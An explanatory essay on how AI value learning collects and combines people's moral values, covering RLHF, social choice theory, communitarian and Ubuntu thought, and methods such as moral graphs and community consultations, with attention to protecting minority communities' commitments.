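# Community moral values in AI value learning: collecting them, combining them and protecting minorities

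## Background: how AI systems learn values and how votes are combined

Value learning is the attempt to use evidence about people to infer what an AI system should aim for. The evidence may be which of two answers people choose, how they behave, or principles they have written down. Developers need value learning because the first stage of building a large language model (the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude) teaches the model only to predict text. A model that predicts text well can still make up facts or ignore what the user asked, so developers train it further on some record of what people want.

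Most of that record comes from individuals, one at a time, and goes into a single model that serves everyone. But people also hold some moral commitments as members of a community, as communitarian philosophers have long argued, and those commitments differ between communities. Developers can train an AI system on these commitments only if their methods of collecting evidence capture them. Even then, a small community's commitments may be lost, depending on how developers combine the evidence. Voting theorists were working on that problem decades before anyone trained a chatbot.

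### Comparisons, behaviour and written principles

The simplest input is a comparison, in which a person reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, turns many such marks into a training signal. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic case, a family of OpenAI models called InstructGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to sample prompts, and trained an existing language model, GPT-3, to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers used these comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score.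 Finally, the language model produced answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

The scores have a definite meaning. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the estimated probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

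Equal scores therefore mean even odds. If 70 people out of 100 pick A, the score gap that best fits their choices is ln(70/30), or about 0.85. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and to save money the researchers gave most comparisons to a single contractor, so the data rarely recorded disagreements. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the preferences came from mostly English-speaking contractors in the United States and Southeast Asia, who followed instructions from OpenAI's researchers. Contractors who had produced none of the training data also preferred InstructGPT's answers, but they came from the same vendors, so their preferences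 are weak evidence about what people outside that pool would prefer. The researchers also warned that the average preference may be the wrong target when a text particularly affects a minority group, and that the group's members may then deserve more weight.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain people's observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives a system a reward and lets it find the behaviour. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, trace the appeal of learning from behaviour to tasks such as driving, where people can show good conduct more easily than they can write a formula for it. They distinguish the inverse method from plain imitation, in which the system copies the demonstrated action without learning a reward. A learned reward can, in principle, guide the system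 in situations that no demonstration covers.

Language model research has recently returned to this idea. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, derive an explicit reward from expert demonstrations alone. A small classifier learns to distinguish the experts' answers from the model's own using a handful of features, and the reward comes from that contrast. The researchers used the same technique to train a single model to adapt its responses to different audiences. This is encouraging for learning community values, although an audience's preferences about answers are not moral commitments.

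Behaviour is ambiguous evidence, however, because many rewards can explain the same behaviour. Family members who always come to the clinic together may believe that illness concerns them all, or they may share one car. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, adds that behaviour reveals little about situations people rarely face, such as emergencies, which can matter a great deal morally.

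Written principles avoid some of this guesswork. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, replaced human labels for harmfulness with a list of about ten principles, called a constitution. The model answers a prompt that invites a harmful reply, critiques its answer against a randomly chosen principle, and then rewrites the answer. The researchers train the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model reads pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. The researchers train a reward model on these picks and on human comparisons for helpfulness. The rest of the procedure is ordinary RLHF, so the method still relies on comparisons, but a model makes the ones about harmfulness by applying written principles.

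The researchers chose the principles. They described their selection as "fairly ad hoc" and said that a wider set of stakeholders should redo it, with adjustments for where and how people will use the model. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them, because it believes a model trained on reasons will handle new situations better. Its model Claude uses the document to generate training data, including rankings of possible responses. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, uses five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation, to reorganise the company's public account of how its models should behave. Anthropic asked outside experts to comment on its document, but each company still decides what goes into its own.

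### From many rankings to one decision

An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one collective choice. An invented case makes the differences between such rules easier to see. Suppose that one health assistant serves 100 people, 70 in a majority community and 30 in a minority community. It must follow a single policy on serious diagnoses:

- (a) address the patient alone;
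- (b) address the patient and offer to include family;
- (c) address patient and family together unless the patient objects;
- (d) address the family first.

Everyone in the majority ranks the policies a, b, c, d, and everyone in the minority ranks them in the reverse order. Real groups are much less uniform. Some of the 70 people in the majority would want their families in the room, some of the 30 in the minority would not, and a few people would belong to both communities.

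Majority rule picks whichever of two options more than half of the voters prefer. With four options, one can apply it to each pair, and (a) beats each of the others by 70 votes to 30. The Borda count uses each voter's whole ranking and gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. A first place among four options therefore gets three points, and a last place gets none.

| Policy | Points from the 70 | Points from the 30 | Total |
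|---|---|---|---|
| (a) patient alone | 210 | 0 | 210 |
| (b) patient, with an offer to include family | 140 | 30 | 170 |
| (c) patient and family together | 70 | 60 | 130 |
| (d) family first | 0 | 90 | 90 |

Policy (a) wins again, and the full collective order under either rule is simply the majority's own.

The two rules happen to agree here, but *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options in which three respectable rules pick three different winners. The Borda count elects C, with 25 points to 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, elects A. Pairwise majority rule has no winner because the majorities form a cycle, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Ranked pairs, the third rule,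 breaks the cycle by discarding its narrowest majority and elects B.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, only a dictatorial rule can combine individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking while meeting three conditions. The rule must work for every possible set of individual rankings, it must rank one option above another whenever everyone does, and its ordering of any two options must depend only on how people order those two. Under a dictatorial rule, one person's preferences prevail whatever everyone else wants.

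The Borda count violates the last of these conditions, as a small change to the health example shows. Suppose the 30 all put (b) first. If they put (a) second, (a) wins by 270 points to 230. If they put (a) last, (b) wins by 230 to 210, even though nobody has changed their mind about (a) against (b). Voters can exploit this by misreporting their preferences. The 30 in the original example like (a) least, and could make (b) win instead by falsely reporting it as their favourite. Conitzer and colleagues point out that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards misreporting, and that ratings have the same weakness. If two evaluators give an answer 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it is worth 3, the average is 5, but the third can lower it to 4 by reporting 0. Using the median instead of the average would prevent this particular manipulation.

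### Pooled feedback already contains a voting rule

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers who pool comparisons from many people have adopted an aggregation rule, even though they may not think of themselves as holding an election. Standard RLHF fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons. It assumes that a single true reward underlies the choices and that departures from it are noise. This assumption is false when evaluators differ because they value different things, but the fitting procedure still produces one score per answer.

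In the health example, if the 100 people compare only (a) and (b), the best-fitting gap in scores is the 0.85 worked out above. A hundred identical people, each unsure and each picking (a) seven times out of ten, would produce the same gap. The reward model's scores therefore don't show whether 30 people consistently prefer (b) or everyone is unsure. Training against those scores pushes the assistant towards (a) for everybody, including the 30 who prefer (b). Conitzer and colleagues call this kind of aggregation "intransparent". The aggregation rule depends on the training objective. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews research that matches common objectives to known voting rules, most often the Borda count.

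Conitzer and colleagues propose making this step explicit. In one design, a jury ranks the answers to each prompt, a stated voting rule merges the rankings, and only the merged ranking trains the reward model. In another, developers train a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer, simulate ratings for a sample that mirrors the affected population, and combine those ratings by a stated formula. The second design could correct for an unrepresentative group of raters like InstructGPT's, but it would rely on the predicted opinions of people who were never asked. Their position paper sketches these designs but does not test them.

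The analogy with voting is limited because an election has a short, fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce endless variations on an answer and changes as the feedback comes in. An and Du relay this caution from earlier work by Dai and Fleisig, and they conclude that results such as Arrow's are suggestive for RLHF but not conclusive. The main point still seems to hold, since a developer who picks a training objective also picks a way of resolving disagreement. Developers who use written principles face the same problem, because somebody has to decide who contributes to the constitution and what happens when contributors conflict.

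### Adding up views or finding principles people can endorse

Gabriel, writing at the AI company DeepMind, asks whether adding up is the right aim. He argues that people hold reasonable moral beliefs that conflict, and that even someone who had found the true moral theory could not expect to persuade everyone else of it. Building an AI system on one doctrine would impose it on people who reject it. The remaining task is to find a fair way of choosing, and here he distinguishes two projects.

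One approach is to collect individual views and combine them fairly, using tools from voting theory and welfare economics. Gabriel thinks this faces formidable obstacles. People's preferences are often inconsistent and can be malicious, and people who have been deprived may learn to ask for little. Maximising the total benefit also ignores how benefits are distributed. Arrow's theorem and related impossibility results are further obstacles.

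The other project looks for principles that people with different beliefs can all endorse. Gabriel borrows the philosopher John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principle for different reasons. Human rights are his leading candidate, because they have been justified within African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. He also considers Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own position in society or their own moral beliefs. Voting on principles after public debate falls somewhere between the two projects, because it counts individual views in order to give shared rules legitimacy.

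For the health assistant, summing selects policy (a). Searching for principles would mean checking whether both communities could accept some policy for their own reasons. Policies (b) and (c) are the obvious candidates, because neither is anyone's last choice and both give the patient a say. The rankings don't show whether either is acceptable, because they record only which options people prefer to others. Finding out would require asking people for their reasons.

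The second project also has problems, most of which Gabriel acknowledges. Existing codes of AI ethics share words such as "fairness", but the people who wrote them disagree about what those words require, and few of those people came from Africa, South and Central America or Central Asia. A vote on principles can also run into the same paradoxes as any other vote, so the problem of choosing an aggregation rule tends to recur when people choose principles.

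Gabriel thinks it may be prudent to align AI with a community's moral beliefs, because shared beliefs help a group cooperate and keep its relationships stable. But wide support within a society does not make an oppressive practice acceptable, and because people in the past took serious injustices for granted, he warns against tying AI too closely to present morality.

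## Deciding what a community's moral commitment is and whether data can hold it

Gabriel suggests that it may be prudent to align AI with a community's moral beliefs, which assumes that a community has such beliefs and that developers could find out what they are. In the health example, all 30 people in the minority ranked (d), telling the family first, highest. They may share a commitment or just have similar tastes. Communitarian philosophers think the difference matters and that an observer cannot detect it by studying the members one at a time. If they are right, an accurate record of every member's choices could still leave out the commitment.

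### What communitarians claim and how liberals reply

Modern communitarianism began as a reaction to Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which sought principles that would hold from every social point of view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Communitarianism*, critics such as Charles Taylor, Alasdair MacIntyre and Michael Walzer replied that people reason about justice in the language and traditions of particular societies, so a theory that sets these aside leaves people too little to reason with.

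Taylor's claim about social goods bears most directly on data. In *Irreducibly Social Goods*, an essay he reprinted in 1995, he argues that the value of some goods cannot be reduced to the sum of what they do for each person. A flood barrier protects a whole town at once, but its value is still the sum of what it does for each household. By contrast, nobody can enjoy frank and equal relations alone, and such relations exist only where people share an understanding that they are worth having. Adding up their worth to each person separately would leave out this shared understanding, which is part of the good.

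Taylor also distinguishes two ways of judging one's own desires. A person can ask which desire is stronger or which is worthier. Someone who decides that their wish to skip a hospital visit is cowardly is making the second kind of judgment, which Taylor calls strong evaluation. People make these judgments with words such as "noble" and "petty", which they learn from those around them.

MacIntyre, in *After Virtue* (1981), makes a related point about practices, which are established cooperative activities with their own standards of excellence. His example is a child who plays chess for sweets. As long as the child wants only the sweets, cheating makes sense. Once the child cares about the skill chess calls for, cheating defeats the purpose. A person can come to want that good only by learning the game and accepting its standards. Walzer, in *Spheres of Justice* (1983), argues similarly that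 a fair share of something depends on what it means to the people sharing it. Medieval Christians organised the care of souls publicly and mostly left the care of bodies to private means, while modern welfare states do the reverse. Whether a diagnosis is a private matter for the patient or an event for the whole household is also a question of social meaning in this sense.

Ubuntu, a tradition of southern African thought, goes further and applies the idea to persons. Its best-known saying is that a person is a person through other persons. The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti argued in 1984 that in African traditional thought, people achieve personhood by taking up obligations in a community, and that they can fail to achieve it. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye thought this gave the community too much authority. In his moderate version, communal relationships partly form a person,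 but the person can still judge and reject what the community values. African communitarians disagree about how much authority a community has, so a developer who programs in "the Ubuntu view" is taking a side in that disagreement.

Rawls made some concessions to his critics. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he presented his theory as an account of the political culture of liberal democracies, and he later accepted that liberal societies should tolerate undemocratic ones that secure basic human rights, consult their members and leave their neighbours in peace. Brian Barry, by contrast, continued to defend liberal egalitarian principles as universally valid. A liberal can also accept most of what Taylor says about social goods. A friendship, for example, requires two people, but it may still matter only because of what it does for the two of them. Will Kymlicka, in *Liberalism, Community and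 Culture* (1989), adds that people can question any role their community gave them, even if they cannot question all of their roles at once.

The communitarians' own examples weakened their case somewhat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Walzer offered the Indian caste system as an order that might be just by its own standards, although many Indian thinkers regard caste as a legacy to overcome. An outsider who infers a society's values from its dominant social arrangement may be recording the values of its most powerful members.

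Developers have to describe a commitment correctly before they can train on it, though they can do this without settling whether every good is ultimately good for individuals. Some commitments refer to what other people think and expect. For example, a person who says "we look after our parents" is reporting what others in their community think and expect, as well as what they want themselves.

### Three things "the community values X" can mean

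In the simplest sense, a community's moral commitment is a majority preference, meaning that most members prefer X. Surveys and comparisons between answers can record this preference if each response is labeled with the person's community. Pooling the responses removes the labels, and even a complete list of preferences leaves out the reasons behind them. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a wide consensus in East Asian societies with a Confucian heritage that children have a profound duty to care for elderly parents. People disagree about policy. Mainland China, Japan and Singapore have made financial support for parents a legal duty, while Korea and Hong Kong have relied more on tax breaks and housing benefits. A poll comparing the two policies could show an evenly divided community and fail to record the duty that both sides take for granted.

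The phrase can also mean that members hold X jointly, and each expects the others to hold it. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert calls this a joint commitment. Her standard example is two people walking together. If one strides ahead without a word, the other is entitled to complain, and neither can end the walk by privately deciding it is over. A joint commitment can survive even when many members would privately prefer something else.

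Suppose we change the health example so that 18 of the 30 people in the minority personally prefer (b), the offer to include family, and the other 12 prefer (c), patient and family together. Suppose also that 27 of the 30 expect fellow members to act on (c) and would feel entitled to reproach someone who shut the family out. A count of preferences would favour (b), but the community has a norm in favour of (c).

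To record the norm, researchers would instead have to ask people what they think others in their community do, what others expect of them, and what they would say to someone who did otherwise. The answers might also reveal that most of the 27 go along with (c) only because each wrongly believes that the rest are devoted to it. In that case, the norm might not last once they talked honestly with each other. So researchers need to record people's private preferences as well as the expectations, and whether people think those expectations are fair.

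Finally, a group can hold X because it adopted X through its own procedures, as when a synod issues a ruling, a council of elders reaches a decision, or a professional body adopts a code. We call this a group ruling. The evidence for it consists of minutes, judgments and founding documents, along with evidence that members accept the procedure as binding. A list of individual preferences contains none of this evidence and can even suggest the wrong conclusion about whether the group holds X.

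### When a group's judgment departs from its members' votes

Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), analyse a puzzle that legal scholars had already noticed in courts with several judges. Pettit named it the discursive dilemma. Suppose the minority community's health council has three members, Ruth, Sami and Tomas. They agree that the assistant should follow (c) if and only if a serious illness is the whole household's concern and patients can still speak openly with relatives present.

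| | Is illness the household's concern? | Can patients still speak openly? | Should the assistant follow (c)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | yes | yes | yes |
| Sami | yes | no | no |
| Tomas | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a different majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. If the council votes only on the conclusion, it rejects (c) and cannot defend that decision to anyone who knows how it would vote on the premises. If it votes on the premises and draws the conclusion from them, it adopts (c) even though two of its three members reject it.

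If there is a third premise and each member rejects a different one, every premise passes by two votes to one. A council that reasons from premises then adopts a policy that every member rejects.

List and Pettit prove that this problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee complete and consistent collective judgments on connected questions like these if it must accept any consistent set of views from the members, count all members equally and treat every proposition in the same way. A group that wants to be consistent has to relax one of these requirements, for example by giving premises priority over conclusions. Pettit thinks that groups which must answer for their decisions over time have good reason to do that, because others will hold them to what they said before.

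The comparisons used in value learning usually capture only the last column. If Ruth, Sami and Tomas each choose between following (c) and not following it, the formula from the previous section gives a score gap of ln(2), or about 0.69, against (c). A reward model trained on their three choices would therefore tend to give a lower score to the policy their council had adopted by reasoning from premises. Adding raters from the same community would not help if they divided in the same way. The developer would need the premises, the votes on them, and the rule the council uses.

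The dilemma arises only when members disagree about the reasons in a crosswise pattern like this one. A more common difficulty is knowing whose procedure represents the community. In the 1990s several Asian officials, most famously Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew, said that their societies put society's interests above the individual's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, critics were mostly right to dismiss this official case as a self-serving defence of authoritarian rule. Intellectuals in the same region drew on the same traditions but reached other conclusions, including that democratic rights in Singapore would strengthen people's ties to family and nation. A ruling is good evidence of a community's commitment only to the extent that members, including those it burdens, recognise the body that made it.

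### Whether comparisons can teach obligations

Some critics of RLHF think it starts from the wrong kind of input. In *Alignment Is Not Enough*, Pasandi and Pasandi (2026) write that preference optimisation cannot represent relational ethics at all, "because relational obligations are not preferences". In their account, a preference is what a user would choose if asked, whereas a relational obligation can arise without anyone choosing it.

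Pasandi and Pasandi are concerned with companion chatbots. In February 2023 the company behind Replika, an app that sells an AI friend or partner, removed its romantic features without warning, and many users grieved as if a relationship had ended. The share of posts about mental health on a large user forum rose from 0.13% to 0.65%. A rater comparing two replies could not have foreseen this grief, because the attachment grew over months and each reply might have looked harmless. Pasandi and Pasandi conclude that the design of such products creates duties that comparisons of single replies do not capture.

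That argument is about what a company owes its users. Duties between members of a community have a different source, so the argument needs some changes before it applies to them. It also has a gap, because preferences could be evidence of obligations without being the same thing, just as the height of a column of mercury is evidence of temperature. Whether comparisons can teach a system about obligations depends on what people are judging when they compare.

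In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) strongly criticize preferences but still see a use for comparisons. They point out that raters in RLHF seldom report what they would like for themselves, and instead judge which answer is more helpful, more truthful or less harmful, under instructions about what those words mean. On this reading, developers are aiming at a standard, and the system learns an approximation of it from the comparisons.

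Researchers could therefore use the same format to record a communal standard. They could ask the 30 people in the minority whether they would rather receive an answer in the style of (b) or one in the style of (c). With the numbers above, the choice would be 18 to 12 for (b), with a score gap of about 0.41. Or they could ask which answer better respects what relatives in this community owe one another. If people answered in line with their expectations, the choice would be 27 to 3 for (c), with a gap of about 2.2 in the opposite direction. The algorithm is the same in both cases, but a developer who merges the two sets of answers as if they were interchangeable gets a score gap that reflects neither what people would rather receive nor what they think relatives owe one another.

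So the claim that obligations cannot be learned from comparisons is too strong. It is more defensible to say that comparisons lose several things that matter to obligations, even when the question is a good one.

Moral judgments can depend on past events. For example, whether a daughter should tell her father his prognosis may depend on a promise she made him last year. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that the usual reward function adds up scores for separate moments, so it can account for a promise only if the description of the present moment records that someone made it. A reward model given a single exchange will not account for the promise unless somebody mentions it there.

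Preferences also leave out the reason for a choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a thin concept because it records only that one option ranked above another. The 27 might choose (c) because they think illness belongs to the household, or because older relatives tend to be better at dealing with doctors. Both reasons give the same answer for a cancer diagnosis, but they may not for a young woman's unplanned pregnancy if her older relatives know nothing about the care she needs. A system that has learned only the choice has to guess. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling decisions in stages, in which people judge the options by several distinct values, weigh those values against one another where they can, and then choose. They think language models may already have learned rough meanings for words like "helpful" from human text, which would make the guess better than random,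 but they doubt that such models are reliable enough to stand in for people on their own.

Economists and computer scientists can model preferences that depend on other people. For example, a mother's utility function can give weight to her son's utility, which in turn gives weight to hers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard this as a partial solution. It can predict what people will do under the influence of family and custom, but it gives no way to judge whether that influence is good, and many social norms are oppressive.

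### The moral graph

If the reasons matter, an obvious response is to ask people for them. The most developed attempt is *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), by Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute. It starts from Taylor's strong evaluation and defines a value as a criterion people use in choosing that is not merely a means to something else. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend needs it to be open, but that is only a practical condition. Whether it is a good setting for an intimate talk counts as a value, because it reflects something the person cares about in friendship.

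The researchers recruited 500 people who matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions a user might ask ChatGPT: a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent asks about a ten-year-old who refuses to do homework, or a user asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used. A chatbot running on GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what the answer should take into account. If the participant offered a slogan, the chatbot asked what good thing it protected, or asked for a story from the participant's own life or for someone they admired. The chatbot then wrote a "values card", a short list of things to pay attention to in such a situation, which the participant could edit until it seemed right. Almost all participants (97%) ended up with a card.

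In the next stage participants compared values. GPT-4 wrote short stories about an imaginary person who used to choose by one card and now chooses by another, and each participant read three of them and said whether the person had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another in a given context if a person who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second, because the first makes clear what was important in the second or balances it against other concerns. When a majority said the person had become wiser, the researchers drew an arrow from the less wise card to the wiser one. The finished moral graph had 85 cards and 100 arrows.

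To find the leading values, they ran PageRank, the method Google's founders devised for ranking web pages. A card scores highly when arrows lead to it from other high-scoring cards. If some participants judge A wiser than B, and others judge D wiser than A, D gets some of the credit that A received from B. A simple vote for the most popular card would lose that information.

This helped in at least one case. The researchers found 60 interviews in which a participant said that she had had an abortion or considered one. The card these women most often arrived at, "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22% of the interviews. As the researchers added more participants' judgments, the card rose to the top when ranked by PageRank and fell slightly when ranked by direct votes. A small group with relevant experience had gained influence without anyone naming its members as experts in advance. This is only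 one card on one question, but a method that lets a minority's insight spread by persuading others is a real alternative to counting votes.

About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought their card had ended up in a fair position. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, since each person saw only their own card and two neighbours, one that others had judged wiser and one less wise. Participants were also rating a diagram that nobody had yet used to train a model. The stories are also a concern because GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story could sway people. Showing half the participants the same change in reverse would be a good way to measure this effect.

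In the health example, suppose one card says to notice what the patient needs to face alone, and another says to notice who will carry the illness with the patient. If the 70 find the first wiser and the 30 find the second wiser, the arrow points to the first, and the minority is outvoted again. But somebody may write a third card, about finding out whom the patient wants in the room and why. People from both communities might judge it wiser than their own, which would move it to the top. A ranking of four fixed policies can't add a new option like this. Klingefjord and colleagues report that their participants converged in this way even on abortion, and that they left out only about 4% of cases as unresolved conflicts. All the participants were Americans, however, and the researchers say it remains to be seen how well the method works in countries such as Nigeria or China.

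The interview poses a larger problem for communities. The researchers deliberately separate values from norms, and the chatbot steers participants away from rules. They give "Follow the word of the religious leader" as an example of a rule, and replace it with questions such as whether the assistant can help the girl find people in her life with more wisdom and experience. Another participant began with the Bible's authority and ended up with ways of connecting the girl's choice to her "personal relationship with faith and conscience". People endorsed these cards, including people who had started from slogans, so the translation can't simply misrepresent them. But the card keeps Taylor's strong evaluation without his social goods, because the original statement said that a member of the church is bound by its teaching, while the card offers an individual some helpful resources for her decision.

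Of the three meanings above, the moral graph can record a majority preference about values, with much better information about reasons than a set of rankings. It can't record what members expect of one another. It also can't record a group ruling, because the researchers supply the procedure that turns cards into a result. A developer could protect the 30 from the 70 by building a separate graph for each community, but the interview would still be designed to collect personal criteria and filter out rules.

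### Thick models of value

A later proposal, *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), leaves more room for norms. It argues that developers should represent values in a structured form, which it calls a thick model of value. Its more than thirty authors include all three creators of the moral graph and two people who co-wrote *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, so its agreement with those works does not independently confirm them.

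Their complaint about preferences partly overlaps with the one above, but they add a point that MacIntyre would recognise. Some rules regulate an activity that people could carry on without them, while others make the activity what it is. In some places people show respect by bowing, and audiences show appreciation by applauding. A preference model can represent bowing as something people find rewarding or as something that benefits them in the long run, but both explanations miss what the bow means. Edelman and colleagues give the practical example of an AI moderator that bans members of a minority for using a slur they have reclaimed. The word means something different when members use it with each other than when outsiders use it, and a rule about the word alone misses that difference.

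Edelman and colleagues are nearly as critical of plain text. An instruction to be helpful does not settle whether a model should give a student the answers to a take-home exam. When the public contributes principles, the list can include statements like "The AI should be fun", and political slogans get in easily because nothing about a text string distinguishes a value from a sign of group membership. The objection is strongest against short lists of principles. Anthropic's current document for Claude answers part of it by explaining the reasons behind its principles, although Edelman and colleagues would presumably reply that the model must still work out how the principles fit together.

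They describe four ways to add structure. Developers can restrict what counts as a value by topic or format, as the moral graph does. They can count a rule as a community's norm only if the community follows or accepts it, or if it came from a legitimate process. They can test whether a value does what values are for, such as letting people with different interests live together on terms they can justify to one another. Or they can accept a new value only if it improves on an old one, for instance by correcting an omission.

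The most useful requirement for communities is the link to practice. A record built on it would contain the text of the norm, evidence that members follow the norm and hold one another to it, and an account of its origin. Such a record would cover joint commitments and group rulings, which the moral graph leaves out. For the minority in the health example, the entry might record that members expect relatives to be present for serious news, that the health council endorsed this on two stated grounds, and that 18 of 30 members would privately like more discretion. A system could reason from that entry when a new case came up.

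Nobody has yet built such a record on any scale. Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as "mostly theoretical", with few implementations, and the moral graph is still their main worked example. They compare their structure to a grammar, which limits how people can speak without determining what they say. The comparison is a little generous, because a format that admits only criteria "constitutive of living well" already settles whether obedience to a tradition is a value or merely a rule, a question on which communities differ. The format's designers should let the communities it describes see it and object to it.

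### What appeals to Ubuntu leave unsaid

Writers on AI ethics often turn to Ubuntu to correct this kind of individualism. Afrika Techno Policy's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) argues that many of them describe a problem such as bias or the exclusion of African voices and introduce Ubuntu as a tradition of care and interdependence, but don't show what anyone should do differently.

Taylor, O'Dell and Murphy (2023), in *Human-centric AI*, come close to this pattern, though the blog does not mention them. They discuss a US health algorithm that used past spending as a measure of medical need. Black patients had spent less because they had worse access to care and more reason to distrust it, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. According to the paper, an Ubuntu framework would have led the developers to include the relevant stakeholders. That is sound advice, but a liberal would give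 it too, without drawing on Ubuntu.

Afrika Techno Policy does find work in which Ubuntu changes the analysis, most clearly on consent. The usual model treats data as belonging to an individual, who may sign it away. If data about one person also reveals things about others, individual permission is not enough, and some authors propose that communities govern such data as a shared resource. This applies directly to collecting communal values. Ten members of a small religious community could each consent to describe its mourning customs to a company without the community as a whole ever agreeing. A developer who took Ubuntu seriously would need the group's consent as well, and would have to work out who can give it.

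Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, also find earlier treatments of Ubuntu and trust in AI "somewhat superficial", and they try to turn Ubuntu into design principles. They replace respect for autonomy, the standard principle of medical ethics, with respect for persons, which is meant to cover a patient's communal ties as well as individual choices. They also want developers to document whom they consulted and how they encoded those people's values. In the health example, a developer following this advice would have to record that the policy came from 100 people, that 70 of them belonged to one community, and what happened to the views of the other 30. Outsiders could check this record, unlike a general commitment to harmony.

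African feminists have raised a different objection. Afrika Techno Policy reports Mensah and van Wynsberghe's (2025) argument that patriarchal readings of Ubuntu can marginalise women, and that the philosophy has to change if it is to guide AI. A developer who asked only the recognised elders what harmony requires would build that reading into the data. Mensah and van Wynsberghe also use Ubuntu to describe environmental damage as a breach of a relationship that includes ancestors and future generations. It is hard to learn such a commitment from people's answers, because ancestors and future generations cannot answer, and the living members who speak for them may disagree about what they are owed.

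## Asking a community what it values

Developers can ask a community what it values by showing members examples of an AI system's behaviour and turning the conversation into rules, or by inviting members to propose principles and vote on them. Either way, researchers have to define the community, find participants, choose what to show them, run the discussion, write the rules, and decide whether to take those rules back for approval. At any of these steps, the researchers' own views can replace the community's.

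Two American projects are the usual reference points. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) reports on focus groups that Google DeepMind researchers held between December 2022 and March 2023 with members of four historically underrepresented groups. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans in 2023 to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. The chatbots in both projects are long out of date, but projects from 2025 and 2026 still follow many of the same steps.

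### Defining the community and finding its members

Bergman and colleagues define a community by the ties that give its members a strong sense of collective identity, but they recruited their 44 participants by demographic category: 12 women, 9 Latina/o/x people, 11 African Americans and 12 Southeast Asians. A Filipino Catholic and a Vietnamese Buddhist could both have joined the Southeast Asian sessions without sharing any religious practice or family custom. Such groups can describe how outsiders stereotype them, which was the study's main interest. They are less suited to describing what members of a community owe one another.

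*Collective Constitutional AI*, an Anthropic blog post from October 2023, describes a project that recruited 1,002 people who resembled the US adult population in age, gender, income and geography. The team had considered recruiting through affinity groups such as Black in AI instead. The survey company's tools did not allow the team to balance the sample by race. The team admitted only people who had recently read about and discussed generative AI, because pilot participants without that background had submitted confused or irrelevant statements.

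The result only roughly represents a national public. A community that makes up 1% of the population would supply about ten of the 1,002 participants. Huang and colleagues chose not to break down the votes by demographic group, partly to protect privacy and partly to avoid claiming to speak for anyone. So a small community's commitment could influence the outcome only if many outsiders also voted for it.

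Asking organisations or experts about a community is quicker than recruiting its members. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes Samiksha, a 2025 project that tested health chatbots in India. The project began with interviews at five civil-society organisations, most of which had already run their own chatbots. The organisations knew what patients ask and which subjects embarrass them, but they disagreed about what a good answer looks like. One favoured reassuring, slightly optimistic replies, while another wanted complete facts with references. Their representatives also told the researchers that their own observations could not replace hearing from users.

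Other researchers rely entirely on experts. In *Lost in Translation*, Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) asked 14 experts from ten countries to define common AI ethics terms from within their own cultures. The experts tended to treat privacy as something a group holds collectively, and fairness as equal access and representation. Their answers are a useful warning that people can use the same word for different norms. But seven of the ten countries had only one expert each, so the interviews cannot show how widely people in those countries share the definitions. When a document attributes a value to a community, it is worth checking whether only professionals supplied it.

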